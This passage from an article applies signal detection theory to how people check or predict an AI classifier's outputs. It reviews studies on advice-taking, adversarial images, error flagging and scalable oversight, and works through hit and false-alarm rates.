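Before she looks at the X-ray, the odds that an output is right are 0.841 to 0.159, or 5.3 to 1. If accuracy is the only goal, she should flag an output only when her own evidence against it is stronger than 5.3 to 1. The best c is ln 5.3 / 1.5, or 1.11, and her rates follow from it:

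H = Φ(0.75 − 1.11) = 0.36

F = Φ(−0.75 − 1.11) = 0.03

The ideal reviewer overrules 36% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the right ones, and about 87% of her final answers are correct. If she relied only on her own impression, she would disagree with 77% of the wrong outputs. She still accepts more than half of those, because her doubts are usually too weak to outweigh the classifier's record.

The low hit rate is appropriate only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The next table compares four policies for the same reviewer over 1,000 outputs, 159 of them wrong. The last column counts a miss as 10 and a false alarm as 1, which might suit a clinic where a flag only sends the X-ray to a colleague for a second look.

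| Policy | Wrong outputs flagged (of 159) | Right outputs flagged (of 841) | Judgements correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 84% | 1,590 |
| Best for accuracy | 57 | 26 | 87% | 1,046 |
| Own impression only | 123 | 191 | 77% | 551 |
| Best if a miss costs 10 times as much | 140 | 313 | 67% | 503 |

The policy with the highest accuracy costs twice as much as the one with the lowest. An employer who wants reviewers to catch most errors therefore has to tell them so, and must expect hundreds of false alarms at this level of skill.

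### The most that two judges can achieve together

The 87% can also be converted to a d′ for the final answers, which measures how well the reviewer and the classifier together tell fractures from intact bones. This d′ is 2.27, compared with 2.0 for the classifier alone. The reviewer's d′ for spotting errors is a different quantity and is still 1.5.

They could do better if the classifier reported how strong its evidence was, instead of only "fracture" or "no fracture". The best way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to add them up, weighting each by its d′. The distance between the means of this sum is d′₁² + d′₂² and its standard deviation is √(d′₁² + d′₂²), so the combined sensitivity is:

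d′(max) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

With 1.5 and 2.0 this comes to 2.5, or 89% correct. No independent pair with these sensitivities can beat it under the model. For a classifier that gives only a yes or a no, Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best result for many pairs of sensitivities and fitted a simple formula to them:

d′(best) ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

This gives 2.31, slightly above the exact 2.27.

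The gains are largest when the person and the classifier are about equally good. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a person and a classifier that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. A person with a d′ of 1 who checks a classifier with a d′ of 2 can raise the combined d′ only to 2.06.

The possible gain in the second case is so small that a slight misjudgement cancels it. Meyer and Kuchar varied the distance between the person's two cut-offs to represent how much she trusts the classifier. If the cut-offs are too close together, the result approaches what she would achieve alone, and if they are too far apart, it approaches what the classifier would achieve alone. A person can therefore make an accurate classifier's results worse by checking them. In the X-ray example, a reviewer who moved her cut-offs only half as far as she should would flag 58% of the wrong outputs and 10%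 of the right ones. She would catch many more errors than the ideal reviewer, but only 85% of her answers would be correct.

### How far people fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people with several such benchmarks. In three experiments, each with data from about 36 people, participants judged whether an image of random blue and orange dots had more blue or more orange. The more common colour had a probability of only 52%. On some trials, participants first saw the judgement of a simulated classifier with a d′ of 3, which they knew was right 93% of the time. After every trial, they learned whether their answer was correct.

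The signal in this study was an orange image, so the hit rates and d′ values describe the final answers about colour. Seeing the classifier's judgement raised d′ by 0.54 on average. Hit rates rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, and false-alarm rates fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. But the classifier alone would have had a hit rate of about 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.07, so participants must have been wrong most of the times they overruled it.

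Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ each participant would have reached under seven rules for combining the two judgements. The table shows how far these predictions were from the participants' actual d′, averaged over the three experiments.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both strengths of evidence by sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Weight both strengths of evidence equally | 0.92 |
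| Use the best two cut-offs | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either judge does | 0.46 |
| Follow whichever judge is better | 0.29 |
| Follow the classifier in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

Only the coin toss would have done clearly worse than the participants. To use the first two rules, a reviewer must know how strong the classifier's evidence is. Participants in two of the experiments saw this strength as a number, but did no better than those who saw only the colour. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

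The participants' cut-offs help to explain the result. For flagging errors, their average c was 0.54 when the classifier's judgement was "orange" and 0.60 when it was "blue", while the best value was 1.19 in both cases. They moved their cut-offs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so they overruled the classifier too readily. Meyer and Kuchar describe the same pattern in many older studies, from factory inspection to the reading of dental images. People adjust their cut-offs too little when signals become rarer or the payoffs change, which researchers call "sluggish beta".

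Another account fits the 2017 data equally well. Each participant may have followed the classifier in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of how sure they were. Bartlett and McCarley consider this less plausible because it fits only if participants' shares are spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%. A study could separate the two accounts by checking whether people overrule the classifier more often when their own evidence is strong.

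People fall further short of ideal performance when the classifier is more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave participants advice that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable versions improved performance, yet participants came closest to the ideal with the 60% version. The ideal response to advice that unreliable is to ignore nearly all of it, and people give advice too little weight anyway. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, varied both the reliability of the advice and the difficulty of the task. Participants fell furthest below the ideal when the advice was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed to follow the advice.

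These tasks are artificial, but results are similar in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. According to *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people with automated help performed most like the least efficient rules. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants had help from a simulated face recognition system that was right 95% of the time. On average they did not beat the system, but some did, including 15 people (about 9% of the sample) who got every answer right.

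Another 37 people in that study matched the system's 95% accuracy. Eight of them accepted all of its decisions. Eight others corrected both of its errors but also overturned two of its correct decisions. Despite their equal accuracy, the first group had a hit rate of 0 and the second had a hit rate of 1.

Most of these experiments penalized misses and false alarms equally, or measured people against a benchmark that did. Someone who brings habits from work where misses are dangerous would look inefficient by this standard. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that the people who relied too little on a classifier were those who had poor ability of their own and a much better classifier to help them. Caution about misses doesn't easily explain this result, which suggests that people don't know how much better the classifier is than they are.

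### Advice compared with independent judgements

If people use advice this badly, an organisation might do better to collect their judgements before they see it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AI advice* with 10 existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people and cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest. They compared people who saw an AI system's advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by pairing judgements that people had made without advice.

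The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI system also explained its advice, the tree was still clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, but less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person added almost nothing.

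To explain the difference, Berger and colleagues describe advice-taking with a d′ and a c. Their signal is correct advice, so a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following incorrect advice. With errors as the signal, the rates become:

H = 1 − (their false-alarm rate)

F = 1 − (their hit rate)

Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign. A positive c in their paper means that a person is reluctant to take advice, that is, ready to flag.

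People who initially disagreed with the AI system switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right answer counts as a false alarm, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.66. These average rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of −0.63, so these people could barely tell good advice from bad and rejected most of both.

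These figures cover only the cases in which the person and the AI system disagreed at first. They cannot be compared with a d′ for all outputs, because a person's first answer has already used part of her evidence. The ideal reviewer in the X-ray example, whose d′ is 1.5 over all outputs, would have a d′ of about 1.0 if a researcher counted only the outputs that her first impression contradicted. The choice of cases affects response bias even more. If people always keep an answer that the AI system shares, as Berger and colleagues assume, then the participants flagged roughly 45% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones over all cases. Their c is then about 0.5, so they appear reluctant to flag, although they appear eager when only the disagreements are counted.

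Berger and colleagues attribute the poorer results with advice to both low discrimination and too little use of advice. Their comparison of the two procedures points mainly to too little use. The tree was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than people with advice when the AI system was right, and 11.9 points less often when the system was wrong. The tree therefore overruled fewer outputs, both right and wrong, as a reviewer with a higher criterion would. It did better overall because the AI systems were right 77% of the time. An organisation that mainly fears missed errors might prefer the people with advice.

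The tree also needs a second person in a fifth to a half of all cases, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labour. Its human judges shared some of the AI systems' weaknesses. The second person sided with the AI system in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human and AI errors were unrelated, people should have been about equally accurate in both situations.

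The best remedy differed between datasets. For the hotel reviews, the AI system was right 87% of the time and people were close to guessing, so people could have matched or beaten the tree just by taking the system's advice more often. For a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI system 84%. People's response bias was already close to neutral on these reviews, so they could have matched the tree only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad.

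## Predicting which inputs a classifier will get wrong

A hospital might decide which X-rays to send to a classifier and which to give straight to a radiologist. The person deciding sees the X-ray before the classifier has run, so she has to guess whether it will be right. People make similar guesses whenever they choose what to use a system for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people see some of a language model's right and wrong answers and then guess where else it will succeed. More capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences, because the models' strengths did not match people's expectations.

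### A guess about the machine

*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), a study of a system that answers questions about pictures, distinguishes between two tasks. In failure prediction, a person predicts whether the system will answer correctly, while in knowledge prediction, the person predicts its exact answer.

Predicting a classifier's failures is a signal detection task. The signal is an input that the classifier will get wrong, and the person flags an input if she expects an error. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, where they showed people labeled images from two classes and asked whether a classifier would label each one correctly.

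In tests of knowledge prediction, the classifier has often got every input wrong. Such a test contains no right outputs, so nobody can raise a false alarm. The signal is instead the label the classifier gave, which the person has to pick out from other labels. A d′ from this kind of test doesn't measure how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Both tasks also differ from checking an answer. A reviewer who sees a clear photograph of a cat labeled "teapot" knows the label is wrong, but someone who sees only the photograph has no reason to expect an error. Conversely, a person may rightly expect a classifier to fail on a blurred X-ray that she can't read herself. If a reviewer's evidence is independent of the classifier's, her d′ for checking outputs equals her own d′ on the task. How well she can predict errors depends instead on whether the inputs that the classifier gets wrong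 look different from the rest.

Suppose someone sorts 1,000 photographs into 500 that look easy and 500 that look hard, and predicts an error on every hard one. If the classifier errs on 5% of the easy photographs and 35% of the hard ones, she flags 175 of the 200 errors and 325 of the 800 correct outputs, for a d′ of 1.39. If it errs on 20% of each, she flags half of the errors and half of the correct outputs, so her d′ is 0, even if she can name the object in every photograph. People therefore predict errors better when the classifier has trouble with the same photographs they do, although this overlap makes the errors harder to spot once they see the output.

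### Images made to fool a network

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on knowledge prediction. Adversarial images are designed to make a classifier err. Some look like meaningless patterns to people, but a neural network (a program that learns to classify from labeled examples) labels them as something familiar, such as "bagel". Others are ordinary pictures with small changes that lead the network to label a daisy "jaguar", for example. Every image in the study had already fooled a network.

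Zhou and Firestone told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer. They recruited 400 people online for the last experiment and 200 for each of the others. After they excluded those who quit early or clicked through too fast, between 161 and 368 remained in each experiment.

In the first experiment, participants saw 48 meaningless patterns one at a time and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify and misclassify images.

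For the later experiments, they mostly reported the share of people who beat chance, not how often people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the original data to calculate the average agreement for all eight experiments. The last column of the table converts these averages to d′ values, which neither paper reports.

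| Experiment | Choice | Mean agreement | Chance | People above chance | d′ (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pattern: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% | 0.9 |
| 2 | Same patterns: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% | 0.4 |
| 3a | Same patterns: one of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% | 0.8 |
| 3b | As 3a, but people simply say what the image is | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% | 0.8 |
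| 4 | Label: one of eight images that look like television static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% | 0.7 |
| 5 | Altered handwritten digit: one of the nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% | 0.3 |
| 6 | Photograph with an altered corner: network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3D object with an altered surface: network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% | 0.3 |

For two options, the conversion uses the forced-choice formula with √2. For m options the model is the same. The person picks the option that seems to fit best, so the network's answer has to beat m − 1 others:

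proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and a computer finds the d′ that gives the observed proportion. The formula assumes that the impressions of fit are independent and have the same scatter. It also treats the average as if all people and images were alike, although they differed.

Participants in Experiment 3b were only asked "What is this?", and they agreed with the network as often as people who were trying to predict its answer. People in the other experiments may therefore have had no theory of the network, and may just have chosen the label that the image most resembled to them. This would fit with *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), which reports that people tend to assume an AI system decides as they do, and tests whether explanations can correct this.

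A blog post, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), objects that people who know a mistake has occurred will look for its cause. Their success would then show that they can work out why a machine erred, but not that they see images as it does. Experiment 3b partly answers this objection, but its participants still chose from a list that contained the network's answer, and Zhou and Firestone accept that people could hardly have guessed the labels without some idea of the options. The person sorting X-rays at the hospital has no such list, and nobody has told her which X-rays the classifier will get wrong.

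People also improved over the eight trials of Experiment 4. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images may help, and that training might therefore help. Elimination could also explain the improvement, because all eight images stayed on the screen while the labels changed, so anyone who avoided picking the same image twice had fewer to choose from each time.

### How much depends on the choice of images and labels

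Dujmović and colleagues object first to counting the people who beat chance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, chance is one match in 48 images, so anyone who matched the network at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on 24 or more images.

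Most of the difference between the average of 10% and the 74% in Experiment 1 comes from the number of labels. Under the model above, a person with the d′ from Experiment 1 would pick the network's label from among 48 about 12% of the time. People were therefore nearly as good at recognising the network's label among 48 as between two. The agreement is still modest, as Dujmović and colleagues say, because a prediction that fails nine times out of ten has little practical use.

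Their more serious objection is that the agreement comes largely from a few of the 48 patterns that look like the object the network named, such as one that shows a chain-link fence. By their count, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the patterns. When they ranked the 48 labels by how often people chose them for an image, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average. Random choices would put it 24th or 25th, so people did see some resemblance, but usually not enough to single out the network's answer.

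Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, with about 200 people in each. The first used ten of the original patterns with four labels each, so chance was 25%. One of the four was the network's label, which it had chosen from 1,000 categories with more than 99% confidence. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Other people saw alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a bright orange curve that the network labeled "volcano". Agreement fell to 28.5%, and d′, converted with the same formula, fell from 0.8 to 0.1.

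In their second experiment, Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out superficial guessing by offering the network's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is very sure of its first choice, its second choice may not be the most tempting alternative for a person.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The original study had used one image per category from a set of five, so Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like their category and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. When participants chose from ten labels, agreement was 26% for images that fooled a network trained on photographs, but close to the chance level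 of 10% for images that fooled a network trained on handwritten digits.

They also generated their own static-like images. People did no better than chance on these overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image. The last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People picked that label more often than chance when the alternative was random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternative was tempting.

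Some of these choices lower agreement, just as random labels raise it. Dujmović and colleagues used their own judgement to pick the tempting labels for their first experiment. For the last, the first author removed any image that did look like the object named by the networks' label. The d′ for picking out the network's label therefore depends on the images and alternative labels used, so no single value describes how well people anticipate a network. In Zhou and Firestone's data, people can often reject a label that has nothing to do with an image, even when the image looks like nonsense. The data from the reply show that people can rarely tell which of several plausible labels the network gave, and that for some kinds of image they can only guess.

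Some attacks alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known altered photograph of a panda. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, however, reports that people who saw altered images only briefly chose the wrong class more often than they did for control images, in which the same alteration was turned upside down. The alterations may have been more effective on people because they came from networks with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. An influence on people's choices also does not mean that they can predict what a network will answer.

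### Unaltered photographs

Most classifiers in ordinary use make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) therefore used unaltered photographs that fool many different image classifiers. For example, a classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as "sundial" or a straw beach umbrella as "broom".

In their first experiment, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. This task is closer to the hospital's problem than anything in the 2019 study, because it included photographs that machines get right. A person could still succeed by picking whichever photograph looked more unusual. In Experiments 2 to 4, people also predicted how the machines would misclassify the photographs, which takes more than noticing that something looks odd.

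These four experiments used two-alternative forced choice. In Experiment 5, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and people could still predict the errors. The stream is more realistic, because hospital staff don't receive X-rays in pairs with exactly one error in each. However, response bias affects judgements of single images, so researchers need hit and false-alarm rates to calculate d′ from a stream.

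The way researchers collect such photographs inflates the scores. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the widely used ImageNet-A collection, describes a technique called adversarial filtration. In essence, researchers gather many photographs and discard those that a network classifies correctly. DenseNet-121, a network of the time, classified only about 2% of the remaining photographs correctly. If a test combines photographs like these with ones that classifiers easily get right, it leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to predict.

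To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose a classifier errs on the 20% of photographs that are hardest for it. A person's impression of a photograph's difficulty has a correlation of 0.4 with its actual difficulty for the classifier. She sees pairs of photographs, one of which the classifier gets wrong, and has to say which. If the researcher draws the pairs at random from all errors and all correct outputs, she is right about 70% of the time, for a d′ of 0.7. If the errors come only from the hardest 5% of photographs and the correct outputs from the easiest half, she is right about 81% of the time, for a d′ of 1.2, even though her ability is the same.

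Filtering for photographs that fool many networks also helps people because errors that all networks make are likely to have a visible cause, such as an odd angle or a partly hidden object. But a hospital uses a single classifier, and some of its errors will be ones that other networks don't make.

How well people can predict a classifier's errors on unselected photographs depends on how far the same images are hard for both. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) tested trained annotators on a revised version of ImageNet-A. Networks did best on the images that both annotators recognised and worst on those that neither did, so some of the same images were hard for both people and networks, even within a set chosen for its difficulty. The overlap may be larger or smaller on ordinary photographs. With less overlap, such as a correlation of 0.2 instead of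 0.4 in the example above, the person would pick the error in only about 60% of the random pairs.

### Newer classifiers

The networks in these experiments are old. AlexNet, which Zhou and Firestone used for their first three sets of results, dates from 2012. No one appears to have published a replication of either their study or the 2023 one with classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

Recent models may well give different results. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people with recent vision models on heavily distorted images. People had been far better at such tasks a few years earlier, but the best models now matched or beat them. On images partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes, the best model did far better than the best person. Someone who expects a classifier to fail on whatever she finds hard would raise many false alarms on images like these.

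Human judgements of difficulty may still be useful elsewhere. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to answer, and these ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. But the experts were rating the questions rather than forecasting the models' mistakes, and they had far more relevant knowledge than the members of the public in the photograph studies.

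Researchers have also trained models to predict a classifier's errors. Han and Zhang found in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* that these models learn especially well from errors on images with very small alterations, the kind that Zhou and Firestone doubted people could decipher.

Better classifiers also err less often, which makes a given sensitivity less useful. A person with a d′ of 1 and no response bias flags 69% of the inputs that the classifier will get wrong and 31% of the others. If the classifier errs on 20% of X-rays, it will get 36% of the flagged ones wrong. If it errs on 2%, it will get only about 4% of them wrong, so a hospital that sent flagged X-rays to a radiologist would send 23 for every error it avoided.

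## Judging outputs the classifier has already given

Once a classifier has labeled an X-ray "fracture", a reviewer can check the label against the X-ray instead of guessing what the classifier will do. In many experiments, people accept or overrule an output in this way, but few of the papers report a d′ for spotting errors. Most report how often people's final answers were right, or how well those answers separated the categories, so readers have to work out the hit rate and false-alarm rate for themselves.

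### An adviser that got worse and then recovered

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort 216 images in each of two sessions. Some sorted pictures of faces and everyday objects into real photographs and AI-generated fakes. Others sorted coloured shapes into two types, using a rule they had to learn from examples. In the first session everyone worked alone. In the second they saw a label with each image, supposedly from an AI system, but a program had decided at random whether each label would be right or wrong.

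The labels came in nine blocks of 24. Each label had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Before starting, one group of participants read a neutral instruction saying that the system had done very well in a test, might still make some errors, and was worth using. The other group read the same information with a sceptical slant. Their version added that errors can be obvious to people, that intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

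Mean d′ was 0.95 without the labels and 1.83 with them. In the second session, it was 2.46 on trials with a correct label and 0.28 on trials with a wrong one. These values measure how well people told the image categories apart, such as real from fake, not how well they noticed the system's errors. Someone who accepted every label without looking would have a very high d′ when the labels were correct and a very negative one when they were wrong. The gap between 2.46 and 0.28 therefore mainly shows how closely people followed the labels.

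The paper also gives the number of labels that people accepted, which is enough to calculate the scores for spotting errors:

| Label | Overruled | Accepted | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,147 | 2,595 | 54.8% |
| Right | 3,266 | 19,288 | 14.5% |

With a hit rate of 0.548 and a false-alarm rate of 0.145, d′ is 1.18 and c is 0.47. Peters and Scharlau do not report these two values, which come from pooling the responses of all 131 people. As a group, people could tell wrong labels from right ones fairly well but were reluctant to overrule them. By the same counts, 79.3% of their final answers were right. Accepting every label would have given 79.7%, so the labels helped people, but overruling some labels did not raise overall accuracy.

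### What the pooled counts hide

The averages for right and wrong labels provide a second estimate, which keeps the participants separate. When the label is wrong, a correct final answer is a hit. When it is right, an incorrect final answer is a false alarm. If d′(right) and d′(wrong) are a person's category scores on the two kinds of trial, then for spotting errors:

d′ = ½[d′(right) + d′(wrong)]

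c = ¼[d′(right) − d′(wrong)]

Strictly, these are averages over the two labels, such as "real" and "fake". They give a d′ of 1.37 and a c of about 0.55 when applied to the means of 2.46 and 0.28. The pooled d′ is lower because combining data from people with different abilities and criteria usually makes them look less sensitive than they are.

People differed greatly, with individual values of d′(wrong) ranging from −3.33 to 3.51. Someone who favours neither category would overrule 5% of the wrong labels at the lowest value and 96% at the highest. The pooled hit rate of 55% would be a poor prediction for a person at either extreme. Pooling also mixes two very different kinds of image and three phases with different error rates.

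The wrong labels were chosen at random, so the errors were unrelated to how hard an image was. People's d′ for spotting errors should therefore have equalled their own d′ on the task, but it was higher than the 0.95 from the first session, probably because of practice. People had already seen the images once, those who sorted shapes could rehearse the rule before the second session, and labels that were right 80% of the time may have taught people something about the categories.

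### Noticing a bad spell without reacting to it

The category d′ was about 2.0 in the first phase, 1.3 to 1.4 while the labels were bad, and 2.0 again afterwards. The worse labels are enough to explain the drop, so people may not have changed how they used them. If people had overruled 54.8% of wrong labels and 14.5% of right ones throughout, their final answers would have been right 82% of the time with 10% of the labels wrong, and 73% of the time with 40% wrong. For a person with no preference for either category, that is a fall in d′ from 1.9 to 1.2.

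Participants did notice that something was wrong. Their trust ratings fell and their distrust ratings rose, but only after the labels' accuracy had dropped below 75%, and neither rating recovered when the labels improved. Peters and Scharlau had expected this experience to make people better at rejecting wrong labels, but participants performed the same in the last phase as in the first.

One possible reason is that reviewers who get no feedback see only how often they disagree with the system, and that rate rises more slowly than the error rate. At the pooled rates, they would overrule 19% of labels when 10% are wrong and 31% when 40% are wrong.

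Differences in trust between people were more informative than changes over time. People who reported more trust gained more from right labels and lost more from wrong ones, with correlations of 0.38 and −0.39. By the formula for c above, people with more trust in the system had a higher criterion for overruling it.

The sceptical instruction had almost no effect. People who read it overruled 55.8% of wrong labels and 14.9% of right ones, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% for the neutral group. Calculated from the counts, d′ is 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 with the neutral one. The criterion c, which a warning might be expected to lower by making people readier to object, is only slightly lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.49.

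Peters and Scharlau found that people given the sceptical instruction improved their category d′ slightly less between sessions (by 0.85) than people given the neutral one (by 0.89). The sceptical instruction appeared to help in only one of the study's four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes. They compare it to chatbot disclaimers, which they doubt have much effect. However, the contrast between the groups was mild, because both had read that the system performed well, and they read the instruction only once, before more than 200 images. Other kinds of warning may work better.

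### First impressions, extra work and pay

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested three other influences on people who check a system's work. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions in 2020, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models.

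The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Independently of this, half had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, and half could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores. Four of these had a wrong figure, so the error rate was 57%.

Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong class of emissions. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, they caught only 31%. If the four wrong figures included one with a spelling error, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong class and one that required understanding the rules, the hit rate was about 0.67. Overall accuracy of about 67% then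 implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.33, which gives a d′ of 0.9 and a c close to 0.

This estimate is rough and depends heavily on one table. The table's figure was right, but seeing that took specialist knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. If that figure was one of the three right ones that counted, the false-alarm rate on the other two was only about 10%.

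The first three figures made no difference to how people judged the rest. This agrees with Peters and Scharlau, whose participants also behaved much as before after a run of errors. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best on a difficult task.

Having to type in a correct value did change behaviour. People flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors but not the false alarms, which makes the requirement sound purely harmful. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a regression with other variables. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy can stay the same only if the false-alarm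 rate falls by 4 percentage points for every 3 that the hit rate falls. So there is no sign that people became worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. They mainly seem to have wanted stronger evidence before taking on the extra work.

Whether that is a problem depends on how serious a miss is. An organisation that wants to catch more errors could have one group of people flag them and another group correct them, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

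Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of them flagged more figures, caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms.

However, the error rate of 57% favoured anyone who flagged readily. Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast both have a d′ of 0.9, but c is −0.2 for the sceptic and 0.2 for the enthusiast. In this test, the sceptic would be right 68% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. With a classifier that errs on 5% of outputs, the sceptic would be right only 61% of the time and the enthusiast 73%, although the sceptic would still catch more of the errors. Researchers would need to compare d′ between the groups to find out whether sceptics are also more sensitive.

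### Checking a model that is usually right

In both of these studies, the reviewer could in principle find the answer by looking carefully. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose questions that most people could not answer alone. The paper is about scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

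In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they gave their own answer, discussed the question with a language model, and gave a final answer. The researchers had asked the model the same questions directly, and it had answered exactly one of each person's four incorrectly. Participants knew the model was usually right.

People reached the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a hit rate of 0.38. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give values of about 0.6 for both d′ and c. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 75%, significantly higher than theirs.

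The true hit rate may be lower. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the correct answer, so the person may have agreed with it without noticing an error. In 40 others, people had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This probably explains why their d′ for spotting errors was higher than their own ability on the task. Before the conversation they were right only 55% of the time, a d′ of about 0.25. Recchia and colleagues warn that the approach would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or could deceive competently.

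Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, and there was no sign that they did worse on the rest. But the comparison was exploratory, and the gain in overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%, was not statistically reliable.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who consulted a model did better than both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model does not.

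In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and better tools. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model.

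After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise on wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms one correct statement in a wrong answer may come to trust the whole answer. The same thing happened in the later part of the study, when people could earn $15 for each correct answer.

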